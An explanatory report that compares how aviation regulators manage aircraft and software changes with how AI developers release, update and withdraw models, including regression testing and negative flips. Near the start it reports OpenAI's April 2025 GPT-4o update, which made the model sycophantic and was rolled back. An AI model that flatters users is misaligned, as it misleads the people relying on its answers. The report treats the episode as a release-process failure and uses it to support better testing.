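OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored the model over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

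In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few people first, to find faults before everyone has it. This works only if the stages last long enough for the faults to appear. OpenAI finished its general release two days before it was sure there was a problem, so spreading the release over Thursday and Friday did little to protect users. The earlier A/B test involved only a few people, but OpenAI misread its results.

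The withdrawal was still much faster than it could have been for aircraft software, which maintenance staff have to load into each aircraft. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. But the withdrawal was also another change for users. In less than a week, someone could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

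OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its wider tests of deception and hallucination (when a model makes things up) more to track progress than to block releases. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

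OpenAI also promised to tell users about subtle updates as well as large ones and to explain known limitations. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected it to be "fairly subtle", and its release notes gave too little information about the changes. An aircraft manufacturer also makes the first judgment about the size of its own change, but it must use a published definition, and the FAA can disagree. OpenAI set its own threshold and made its promise voluntarily.

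### Pinned versions and withdrawal dates

By the April 2025 episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. An organisation that has pinned a version avoids silent updates of this kind. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 identifies the pinned version, much as a part number identifies a version of aircraft software.

Unlike an airline, the organisation usually does not hold its own copy of the software, so it needs to know how much warning it will get before the developer withdraws the software. The table shows the minimum notice in policies on the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) at various dates in 2026. Anthropic's figure comes from *Model deprecations* as it stood on 3 December.

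| Developer | What changes | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withdrawal of a generally available model | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Withdrawal of a specialised variant or image model | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Withdrawal of a preview model | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Withdrawal of a publicly released model | 60 days |
| Google | Withdrawal of a preview model | 2 weeks |
| Google | Replacement of the model behind a "latest" name | 2 weeks |

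OpenAI says it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its November list also includes some shorter notice periods, with no explanation. For example, OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would withdraw two dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for a model that many customers would regard as generally available.

Even a long notice period may leave little time to test the replacement. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement, which it had released only on 29 September. A customer who began testing in June would have had to start with some other model, then decide whether to test again once GPT-6.1 Sol was available. Anyone who waited for GPT-6.1 Sol had 73 of the 183 days left to test it.

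For most of its current models, Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to withdraw them, typically about a year after release. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic lists its withdrawal as "not sooner than" 22 September 2027. It announces the actual date later. The six withdrawal announcements it made from December 2025 to November 2026 gave customers 60 to 62 days' notice, compared with about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025.

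Anthropic says it withdraws models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this takes models away from users who value them and researchers who are studying them. An airline is in a stronger position because it can usually keep flying the 737s it owns while it prepares its pilots for a newer version, even if Boeing has stopped building the old one.

The model behind the name a customer uses may also change. Google advises most organisations to use a specific stable model for their products, though it says only that such models "usually" don't change. It points other names, such as gemini-flash-latest, at a new model with every release. Google Cloud also offers names that automatically move to the newest stable version. Such names let customers get improvements without editing their software, but unlike a controlled part number, they don't identify one fixed version.

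Requests for one numbered version of a model are sometimes sent to another. On 9 March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected requests for gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A customer's software could keep working while a different model produced the answers. This avoids a breakdown, but an error message would at least have told the customer that something had changed. Anthropic instead lets requests to a withdrawn model fail.

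Most of the retesting falls to customers. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. It also lists 30 November 2026 as the date it will withdraw its own evaluation tools, and directs customers to another product, Promptfoo. Customers who keep their tests in OpenAI's tools and still use GPT-5 therefore have to move both within two weeks of each other. Google Cloud's short procedure for customers in a hurry is to switch to the recommended model, test the critical features and release the software as usual.

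Pinning a model version gives an organisation time to do this work. If the organisation switches on the final day without testing, pinning has only delayed any unexpected changes in the model's behaviour.

### Approving future changes in advance

Aircraft certification is slow partly because a major change needs its own approval. If AI developers had to wait for a regulator before each model release, many would have the next model ready before the previous one was approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them.

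Congress put the predetermined change control plan into law in December 2022. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a medical device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without seeking authorisation for each one.

The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on plans for AI devices divides a plan into three parts. The first is a list of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, retraining, performance tests and the procedure for updating devices in use. The protocol must state in advance which results are acceptable. The third is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and considers their combined effect. OpenAI's April update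 illustrates why the combined effect matters.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives a hypothetical example of the limits of such a plan. Software in an intensive care unit warns staff when a patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer has an agreed plan to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer may release a retrained model that produces fewer of them. If it finds that the model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it must return to the FDA, because the plan did not cover that claim.

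The law also prevents approved changes from becoming the standard for other devices. Many manufacturers get a new device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. They must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA authorised before any changes under that device's plan. This limits the gradual drift that comparing neighbouring versions of the 737 allows.

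The approach is attractive for AI tools with a narrow job, where the manufacturer can say what should improve and measure whether it has. It is harder to apply to a general chat assistant, because the developer may not know which tasks a new model will do differently until people use it. An organisation that buys access to the model also cannot promise a regulator what the developer will change next. The organisation could still write its own plan for the task it gives the model, and fix the tests and pass marks before the new model arrives.

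### Whether a model may learn in flight

European regulators have taken a more cautious approach to machine learning in aircraft. EASA says its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and are meant to provide a basis for using AI in other areas of aviation later. The agency published them on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and opened them to comment for three months.

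The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as part of a team. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular aviation domains. EASA intends to amend the rules for aircrew and air traffic controllers, among others, according to its outline of the project. The November 2025 text alone would therefore not settle how an airline could use a particular AI system.

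EASA set out its approach to learning in service most clearly in its guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, the concept paper that preceded the proposal. The guidance covered models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen, and excluded models that continue to learn from new data while in use. A manufacturer could train a better model later, but would presumably have to get it approved as a design change.

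Test results for a frozen model still apply once it is installed in an aircraft, because the model does not change after testing. If it kept learning, two aircraft that left the factory with the same software could behave differently after a year on different routes, and a pilot moving between them would have no list of differences to study. The disadvantage is that a frozen model cannot adapt when conditions change and will repeat an error until the manufacturer replaces it.

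A frozen model still lacks the traceability that DO-178C calls for, because its behaviour comes from training data. EASA's 2026 paper on its approach to AI therefore calls for robustness tests and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. It also calls for evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. The framework also includes performance monitoring and configuration control, so regulators expect to watch the model in service as well as test it beforehand.

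Chat assistants are further from approval under these rules than systems such as image recognition. The November 2025 proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to extend the framework later to generative AI and to reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that OpenAI used in its GPT-4o update.

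## Listing what differs between two versions

After a regulator approves a new version of an aircraft, pilots need to know how it differs from the one they already fly. The manufacturer's engineers record every change, but many of these changes, such as a bracket's new part number, don't matter to pilots. Pilots need a shorter list of the changes that affect how the aircraft flies or what they have to know and do.

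### The FAA's two tables

The FAA sets out this list in two differences tables. The design table covers the parts of the aircraft, such as the autopilot, fuel system and landing gear. The manoeuvre table covers what pilots do, from the preflight inspection to handling emergencies. The manufacturer proposes the entries and the Flight Standardization Board validates them.

Both tables have the same columns. The rows below are samples from the FAA's September 2025 guidance, slightly reworded, and compare two unnamed aircraft. The letters are differences levels, from A (reading a notice) to E (a full flight simulator or the aircraft).

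| Table | Item | Difference | Flight characteristics change? | Procedures change? | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Autoflight | Guidance bars for take-off and go-around start at 12° rather than 8° | No | No | A | A |
| Design | Communications | New audio system | No | Yes | B | A |
| Design | Communications | Pilots tune the radios through units called RFMUs | No | Yes | C | A |
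| Manoeuvre | Preflight inspection | Pilots also inspect a tailskid | No | Yes | A | A |
| Manoeuvre | Normal take-off | Flap 1 not certified for take-off | No | No | A | A |
| Manoeuvre | Normal take-off | Optional use of autothrottles | No | Yes | C | C |
| Manoeuvre | All phases of flight | Speedbrake with variable positions | Yes | Yes | D | D |

The new radio units don't change how the aircraft flies, but pilots have to tune the radios differently, so they practise on a training device. The checking level is only A, which means pilots aren't tested straight away. The speedbrake, which slows the aircraft, changes both how the aircraft flies and what pilots do, so they must practise and pass a check in a device that simulates flight in real time.

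The row on flaps is less convincing. A pilot used to taking off with flap 1 would have to choose another setting, yet the sample lists no change of procedure and requires only a notice. The example is invented, but any such table has the same weakness, because its entries describe the aircraft and the risk depends partly on the pilot's habits.

The FAA's draft report on the 737 includes a full-length example that compares the 737-800 with the 737-8. The design table has 75 rows, covering differences such as a longer nose landing gear, new display screens, four relocated circuit breakers and some indications changed from blue to amber. Twenty-seven rows record a change of procedure, and none records a change in flight characteristics. No row requires more than Level B training, such as a lecture or a computer lesson.

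The manoeuvre table has six rows, and three of them require special training for the MAX, which the FAA marks as Level E with an asterisk. One of these rows covers MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two MAX accidents. Pilots must see a demonstration of MCAS activating, yet the design table lists "Added MCAS" as a Level B item that changes neither flight characteristics nor procedures, so anyone who read only that table would badly underestimate the training.

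The same report has a table for the change in the opposite direction, from the 737-8 to the 737-800, and the two tables are inconsistent on five flight-control features, including the spoilers. In the first table, adding these features does not change flight characteristics, but in the second, removing them does. Pilots may notice losing a feature more than gaining one, or people may have judged the same feature differently on different occasions. Either way, the "yes" and "no" entries are judgments, although they look like measurements.

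### Adapting the list to one airline

An airline can't use these tables unchanged, because its aircraft may have different equipment from those the FAA compared. It draws up its own tables, called operator differences requirements. It chooses a base aircraft, usually the one its pilots qualified on first or the one it owns most of. It then lists how its other aircraft differ from that one and how it will train pilots for each difference. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline approves the tables.

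The 737 manoeuvre table has a row for an optional tailskid that pilots must inspect before flight. An airline that never bought the tailskid does not need that row. An airline with head-up displays on only half of its 737-8s needs extra rows to compare aircraft with the same model number.

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC2 ORO.FC.240 Operation on more than one type or variant*, an airline takes each design difference that affects flight characteristics or procedures and analyses it again in the manoeuvre table, for normal, abnormal and emergency situations. This second analysis should catch a change that looks harmless as equipment but matters when an engine fails. The airline then enters the differences levels in the column that states how it will comply.

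Regulators and the industry have disagreed about how detailed the published tables should be. The FAA removed references to operator differences tables from several appendices of its *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016) and introduced its own differences tables instead. ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, objected in *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019). It argued that the manufacturers' tables contained "significantly more data" and were the basis for good training, and it asked the FAA to at least refer to them in its reports.

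The current guidance leaves the airline's tables to a separate handbook for inspectors, but notes that any tables the manufacturer has produced are available. A short official list is easier to check and approve, but an airline with an unusual fleet has to look elsewhere for details that the list leaves out.

### How small changes add up

The FAA summarises the differences tables in a master table, which gives one minimum level of training for each move between groups of aircraft. This minimum is the highest level that appears in the detailed tables. That is a sensible way to choose a training device, but it doesn't reflect the number of differences, so sixty differences at Level B produce the same result as one.

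The 737 report contains a good example of what this can hide. A pilot moving from the original 737 to the Classic needs at least Level C training. Moving from the Classic to the Next Generation also requires Level C, if the newer aircraft has the more traditional display format. But a direct move from the original 737 to the Next Generation requires Level D. Someone who compared only neighbouring generations would find two moderate steps and miss the larger one. (With the Next Generation's other display format, the step from the Classic is already at Level D.)

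The FAA's master table marks direct moves from the original 737 or the Classic to the MAX as "Not Evaluated".

The FAA's 2025 guidance calls it "imperative" to choose a base aircraft that lets evaluators consider both the most significant differences and the sum of the changes over the design's life. Differences that are acceptable one at a time may together require more than Level D training, in which case the new version needs its own type rating. A manufacturer might prefer the most recent version as the base because the list of differences will be shorter, but the guidance gives the FAA grounds to insist on an older one.

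A manufacturer developing a new version of an existing design should also list the features that might affect pilots, with its assessment of each and any data behind a finding of no effect. Reviewers can then question the manufacturer's decision to leave something out, which is hard when a list contains only the changes somebody thought important.

### What AI release notes leave out

An AI developer usually announces a new model in a release note, which briefly describes what has changed. For major models it may also publish a system card, a longer document about the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. These documents are the nearest equivalents to the differences tables, but developers write them for a wide audience. The comparison below describes what someone who already uses the old model can typically learn from them.

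| Column in the aviation tables | What the developer's documents can offer | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Broad areas such as coding, writing or safety | The particular tasks the organisation gives the tool |
| Difference | Improvements and average test scores | The kinds of case the new model gets wrong and the old one got right |
| Flight characteristics | General changes in tone, speed or length of answer | Whether the familiar signs of a poor answer still apply |
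| Procedures | Advice on adjusting prompts | What to check more carefully, and what to stop doing |
| Training and checking | Often general guidance on use | How much practice these users need before relying on the new model |

Webtekno, for example, reported that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra found the tests it writes more focused. A programmer could act on this by checking what the new tests omit, since they might miss something the old model's tests covered. But the programmer would have to work out the need for that check alone. An entry in a differences table would state whether the procedure for reviewing code should change.

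Release notes also lack an equivalent of "Not Evaluated". If a note does not mention contract summaries, a law firm cannot tell whether the developer tested them and found no difference or never tested them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even a thorough note based on its test results could not have warned users about the problem.

Better release notes would help, but no developer could fill in the whole table, because developers don't know what each customer uses the model for or what the customer's staff have learned to watch for. Airlines face a smaller version of this problem, so they adapt the manufacturer's list. An organisation that uses an AI tool has to find many of the differences itself.

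### Testing a new model on old cases

The usual way to list what differs between two models is regression testing. The organisation collects cases from its own work, establishes the correct answer to each, and gives them to both the old and new models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that "regression" is the software industry's term for a system getting worse after an update.

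Suppose an insurer tests two models on 500 past claims. The old model handles 430 (86 per cent) correctly and the new one 450 (90 per cent). The insurer can sort the claims into four groups.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model right | 415 | 15 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 35 |

The 15 claims that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all the cases:

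negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong now ÷ all cases = 15 ÷ 500 = 3 per cent

The 35 claims that have gone from wrong to right are positive flips, at a rate of 7 per cent. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here 4 percentage points. An average score therefore gives little information about new errors. A rise from 86 to 90 per cent could involve anywhere from 0 to 50 negative flips.

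The insurer should also read the 15 claims. If they are all minor windscreen repairs, it may readily accept the new model. If they are all injury claims, the staff who handle those claims need to know before the change. Reading the claims would provide the information missing from the release note, but only for the sampled cases.

Small changes can add up across AI models as they do across aircraft versions. An organisation might test every release on the same 1,000 cases but compare it only with the release before. If each update corrects 30 cases and breaks 20, accuracy is 5 percentage points higher after five updates, but up to 100 cases that the original model handled correctly may now go wrong. To find them, the organisation has to compare the latest model directly with the one its users learned on. At OpenAI's pace of release, five updates could take less than a year.

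### What research on negative flips has found

Much of the early work concerned image recognition. In 2021, Yan and colleagues trained new image classifiers to improve on old ones while still agreeing with them where they had been right. That same year, Xie and colleagues extended the study of negative flips to language systems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes one way the flips arise. When an update teaches a classifier additional categories, the boundaries between neighbouring categories move closer. A photograph that the old model confidently labelled "dog" might then fall just inside a new category for wolves.

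*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and brought the issue to wider attention. In the first version of the paper, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many readers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. They also criticised a coding test in which the June version lost marks for putting formatting symbols around code that might have been correct.

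The criticism is right about ability, but the changes could still have mattered to users. Software that ran the model's code directly would have stopped working, however good the code was. Whether something counts as an error depends on how the answer is used, so organisations have good reason to test their own cases in the form in which they use them.

In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues developed MUSCLE, a method that trains an adapter (a small addition to a language model) to make a new version more compatible with the old one. Other researchers have blended the internal numerical values of the old and new models. These methods are mainly useful to developers and to organisations that run their own copy of a model.

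Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested six updates to models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every update improved average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but negative flips still occurred.

One example is a simple problem about a teacher's income. She teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. The older Qwen model gave the correct answer, $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, which is what she would earn from 13 classes a week instead of 33. Presumably it counted the five weekday classes once instead of five times.

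On a set of 164 programming problems, each update produced between 10 and 17 negative flips, or roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the set. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives a higher rate. Ten flips would be 6 per cent of the 164 problems but 23 per cent of the 43 that the weakest old model solved. Published rates can be compared directly only if they use the same denominator.

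The study used small models and excluded those that reason at length before answering, so its figures are a poor guide to the rate of negative flips in the latest commercial models. They do show that negative flips can accompany a clear improvement in a language model, as Bansal and colleagues found earlier with simpler systems.

A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. If it is right nine times out of ten, two runs of the same version have a 9 per cent chance of producing a right answer followed by a wrong one (0.9 × 0.1). A careless test would count this as a negative flip, although the model had not changed. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by making the models always choose the most probable next word or word fragment. They also describe work by Cacioli (2026), who ran each case repeatedly to separate real changes from chance. An organisation that uses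 a model with its normal settings would do better to follow Cacioli, and to compare the old model with itself first.

A tool can also get worse even when the language model stays the same. Many tools search a collection of documents and have the model answer from the results. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the negative flips that occur when a developer replaces the search component. Tests should therefore cover the whole tool, including its search component and instructions.

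### Why the list will always be incomplete

Engineers know what parts an aircraft has, and the industry groups them under standard numbered headings. In the 737 tables, flight controls come under 27 and fuel under 28, so a reviewer would notice if a manufacturer left out the fuel system. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's behaviours, because users can type anything and a small change in wording may produce a different answer.

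Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty can help organisations predict where the new errors will be, but only on some tasks. They measured how often the old model was more uncertain about a negative flip (a case it got right and the new model got wrong) than about a case that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For multiple-choice questions the scores were fairly good, at 0.74 to 0.84 on the main test for the five updates between broadly comparable models. On the 164 programming problems they were 0.44 to 0.64, so a case that the old model handled with confidence was often no safer than one it got right with less confidence.

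The new model's own confidence was a useful warning on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the researchers knew the old model had answered correctly. In ordinary use nobody has that information, and without it the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Some other signals held up better, though none worked for every task and update. Customers of many commercial models also cannot access the internal data these signals require.

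The remaining option is sampling, in which an organisation lists its main tasks, such as summarising reports and drafting replies, and tests a number of cases from each. If it tests enough typical cases, it will get a fair estimate of how often the new model makes new errors in each task. It may also find a pattern that it can explain to users, such as mistakes with handwritten forms.

The sample size limits which error rates the organisation can rule out. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases. An insurer that tests 300 claims and finds no negative flips can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 per cent. If it handles 10,000 claims a month, that could still mean up to 100 new errors a month.

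A random sample may contain no rare cases with serious consequences, so the insurer should add some deliberately, as Lyall and New did when they selected the potentially critical tasks for closer study. Even then, the tests will not cover a task that staff have started giving the tool without telling anyone, or a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

The FAA doesn't expect a list and a formal check to reveal everything. It acknowledges in its guidance that a check samples a pilot's knowledge and skills in a limited and highly structured setting. For larger differences, pilots in the evaluation therefore also fly realistic flights with typical weather, routes and air traffic control. An organisation could similarly have a few experienced users work with the new model for a week before everyone else gets it. The FAA also revises its requirements when experience in service shows a need.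 An organisation can likewise add each new mistake its users find to its test cases, so it can tell if a later model repeats it.

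## Deciding how much training a change requires

Once the differences are listed, someone still has to decide how pilots should learn about each one. Pilots may need only a notice about a radio panel that has moved, but they may need many hours of practice with a new kind of display. The FAA grades each difference from A to E and has six standard tests for deciding what pilots need. In most of them, members of the Flight Standardization Board watch pilots fly the new version and judge how well they cope.

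### Five levels of training

Each level sets the least demanding kind of training an airline may use. The examples for Levels B and D below come from the FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007), an earlier draft of its guidance.

| Level | Training | When it is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a notice or a revised manual page | Pilots only need to know about the change | A touchscreen replaces an older control unit on the 737 |
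| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | The system works much as before, but pilots must understand the change | Hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200 |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | Pilots must master a particular system or task | A different flight management system, the computer that holds the route |
| D | Practice on a device that simulates flight in real time | Pilots must combine several skills while flying | Displays and switch positions of the 767-200 and 767-400 |
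| E | A high-fidelity simulator or the aircraft | Only a realistic setting will teach the skill | A head-worn display that shows flight data and sensor images |

Level A has the strictest conditions because nobody confirms that pilots have understood the notice. The FAA allows it for changes that pilots will see for themselves, such as a relocated radio panel, and changes that do no harm if pilots forget or never read about them. It also allows Level A for changes to emergency checklists that pilots read aloud as they act, since they don't have to remember the new steps.

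One of the FAA's examples of a harmless change is a new engine mount that causes more vibration during descent. The example is awkward because at Kegworth, pilots who had to interpret unfamiliar vibration shut down the wrong engine. The mount itself may be harmless, but a pilot who has forgotten the notice about it could mistake the vibration for a fault. Anyone classifying a change as Level A therefore has to consider what pilots might do if they don't know about it.

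A change requires Level D training rather than Level C if pilots can't learn the task separately from flying. A pilot can practise entering a route at a desk, but has to practise using an unfamiliar speedbrake while controlling the aircraft. At Level D, the FAA permits simplified devices only if the simplification doesn't teach pilots something wrong, because the training itself could then cause negative transfer.

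One change may need training at two levels. The FAA describes an optional 737 procedure in which pilots who abandon a landing set the flaps to 5 as they climb away. Pilots learn the rules and speeds at Level B, then practise the procedure at Level D, including with an engine failure during the climb. Pilots who have done this training on the Next Generation don't have to repeat it for the MAX.

The letter describes the method of training, and the number of hours can vary. For a move from the 737 Classic to a Next Generation aircraft with the newer display format, the FAA specifies at least 12 hours of interactive computer training and 6 hours in a Level D training device. Pilots then fly with an instructor or check pilot, for at least five hours over two flights if they are coming from a Classic without electronic flight displays.

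### Separate levels for checking

The FAA also sets a level of checking, which can differ from the training level. At Level A, pilots take no check straight after training, although later routine checks should cover the difference. Level B requires a check on the system or task, such as a written or oral exam. At Level C, pilots must demonstrate the skill on a suitable device. Level D adds a partial proficiency check in a real-time flight setting, and Level E normally means a full proficiency check in a high-fidelity simulator or the aircraft.

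An entry of C/B means Level C training followed by a Level B check. This combination makes sense when pilots need practice to learn a system but an examiner can test their understanding of it with questions.

The FAA requires every 737 MAX pilot to fly an MCAS demonstration, but sets the checking for it at only Level A. A demonstration can show a pilot what the system does without requiring them to meet a standard. It therefore provides less evidence than a check against a standard would that the pilot would recognise the same behaviour a year later.

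### A different requirement in each direction

The master differences table lists a training level and a checking level for each move, with a separate entry for each direction. These are four of the moves in the FAA's draft 737 report.

| From | To | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Next Generation | MAX | E* | B |
| MAX | Next Generation | B | B |
| Next Generation, traditional displays | Next Generation, newer displays | C | B |
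| Next Generation, newer displays | Next Generation, traditional displays | D | C |

In the first pair, a pilot needs more training to move to the newer aircraft than to go back to the older one. In the second, returning to the older display format takes more training than leaving it. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that going back is always easier or always harder. The board tested the course from the 737-800 to the 737-8 in 2016 and a separate course for the opposite direction in September 2017.

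An airline could easily overlook the display requirements because both aircraft are Next Generation 737s. These requirements appear in a note in the table entry, below a basic requirement of only A/A.

The asterisk beside Level E refers to the special MAX training. Level E training normally leads to a separate pilot rating, but the FAA makes exceptions for some systems. A head-up display, for instance, may need Level E training without requiring a separate rating. The MAX also kept the 737 rating despite its special training.

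### The six tests in order

The manufacturer proposes the levels and the tests that might justify them. Before testing begins, it agrees with the FAA on the test pilots, the criteria and what each possible result would mean. This limits the temptation to reinterpret a disappointing result.

| Test | Question | Training on the new version first? | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
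| T1 | Are the versions functionally equivalent for pilots? | No | Level A or B | Usually T2 and T3 |
| T2 | Do they handle alike? | No | T3, with levels up to D available | Level E and T5 |
| T3 | Does the proposed differences training work? | Yes | The board sets levels up to D | Revise and retest, or move to Level E and T5 |
| T4 | Would a less strict currency requirement be safe? | No general rule | The board accepts the change | The existing requirement remains |
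| T5 | Does a full or transition course prepare pilots for a new type? | Yes | The board validates the course | Revise the course and normally retest |
| T6 | Can take-offs and landings on one aircraft count towards recent experience on another? | No | Full or partial credit | The credit tested is refused |

In T1, the pilots are current on the old version and have had no training on the new one. They first take a flight check on the old version, to give the board a measure of their normal performance, and then a check on the new version that covers the differences. If the board trained them beforehand, a good result wouldn't show whether they had needed the training.

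A manufacturer that expects to need more than Level B can skip the T1 test. If it takes the test and fails, it may still get credit for the items that pilots passed.

Untrained pilots also fly T2, which compares how the two aircraft respond to the controls. They perform selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in the old version and then in the new one. The board judges their performance and how much harder they found the new aircraft. A safety pilot from the manufacturer may set up systems and manage checklists, but may not help with handling.

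That assistance keeps pilots from failing a test of handling because of an unfamiliar switch. It also makes the task easier than real flying, where the crew would have to operate the switch themselves. A pass in T2 therefore shows that pilots can control the aircraft without special training, but not that they can manage the whole cockpit.

A new version of an aircraft fails T2 when the board finds a major handling difference at a critical point in the flight, or many smaller ones. It then needs its own pilot rating. The manufacturer can still use the results to argue for a shorter course for pilots of the older aircraft, since much of the cockpit may be familiar.

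For T3, pilots take the proposed differences course before the board tests them. They take a pass-or-fail check, then fly in the conditions of an ordinary airline service. In this second part, the board can see how pilots handle several demands at once, such as a runway change from air traffic control while the crew is dealing with a fault on an unfamiliar display.

The board can also study mistakes that flying both versions might cause, and flights with broken equipment that the airline may legally leave unrepaired for a time. The FAA advises evaluators to choose scenarios based on how likely a failure is, how serious it could be and how soon a pilot would notice and correct it. The manufacturer must successfully complete this part before the board first assigns differences levels.

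T4 concerns how often pilots must practise or perform particular tasks, so a manufacturer needs T4 only when it wants to relax an existing requirement.

T5 covers aircraft that are new or too different for a differences course. Pilots take the proposed training, then a full proficiency check and, where appropriate, realistic line flights. If a new type gets no credit from an older one, pilots may train in a simulator but must take the rating test in an aircraft.

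In the T6 test, pilots receive refresher training on the old aircraft and then make at least three take-offs and landings in the new one without the autopilot. The test plan should account for different weights, balance and crosswinds, because two aircraft that feel alike on a calm day might feel less alike on a windy one.

### Why failure does not lead to an easier level

If pilots fail T3 after Level D training, the manufacturer can revise the course, the procedures or the system and try again. The result may then be Level D or E, but not C, because the FAA's general rule is that a failure can't lead to a lower level. If pilots struggled after real-time practice, the board has no reason to think that practice on a single system would be enough.

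The manufacturer can make a new proposal at a lower level if the technology, aircraft design, training method or training device changes enough. This exception is reasonable because the earlier result was for a different system or course.

When poor training caused the failure, the manufacturer revises the course and the board repeats T3 with different pilots. The first group has already practised on the new version, so it might do better even if the revision didn't help. Requiring a revision also makes it harder to pass by luck. If a poor course had a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts without revision.

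The board has to use judgment when one pilot performs badly. The FAA's guidance allows it to decide that the pilot had an unusually bad day. Rejecting a sound course because of one bad day would be unfair, but one pilot's poor performance may also be the first sign of a rare problem with the aircraft.

### When analysis replaces a test

The FAA may evaluate a change by analysis instead of a flight test if it doesn't affect handling, makes no significant difference to systems or procedures, and needs no more than Level B training. Typical examples are a higher passenger limit, a minor electronics upgrade and a conversion from passengers to cargo. In February 2018, the board found by analysis that a converted 737-800 freighter was functionally equivalent to the passenger version.

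The board may also complete T2 by analysis. The FAA says it should usually be obvious when a change will not affect handling. If it isn't, evaluators can ask FAA engineers for data or use the manufacturer's flight tests.

This saves pilots from spending hours confirming that a new cargo door hasn't changed the controls. But an analysis can examine only effects that someone has thought of, and a pilot in a test may do something nobody expected. The FAA's list of suitable changes even includes new engines, provided they don't require significant changes to the flight controls. The condition matters because engineers may need to alter the controls to compensate for the engines' effects on the aircraft.

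### Three versions of flight-control software

The board also tested software changes to the 737's flight-control computers. The FAA's record of these evaluations shows what each test can establish.

| Date | Software | Evaluation | Finding or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | P11.1 | T2, comparing the 737-800 with the 737-8 | Handling results from 2016 remained valid |
| March 2019 | P12.1 | T1, comparing it with P11.1 | Functionally equivalent for handling and pilot training |
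| September 2020 | P12.1.2 | Operational evaluations | Examined the software with revised emergency checklists and all the proposed pilot training |

The first evaluation checked whether the revised software had changed the relationship between the older aircraft and the MAX. The second, narrower evaluation compared two versions of the MAX software. It found P12.1 equivalent to P11.1, so pilots needed no extra training for the change between them.

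That finding did not show that their existing training was adequate. If the original course omits something important, testing for equivalence with the previous version can leave the omission in place. This mattered for the MAX because its original differences training had left out MCAS. The September 2020 evaluation was broader because the board considered the software, the checklists and the training together.

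### What eight pilots could detect

In May and June 2026, the board compared the handling of the 737-10 with that of the 737-8 in a combined T2 and T3. It also used Boeing's fixed-base simulator to decide what training pilots needed for the Enhanced Angle of Attack system. The resulting differences tables have 21 rows for the move from the 737-8 to the 737-10. Nine of the rows record a change of procedure, but all 21 require only Level A training and checking.

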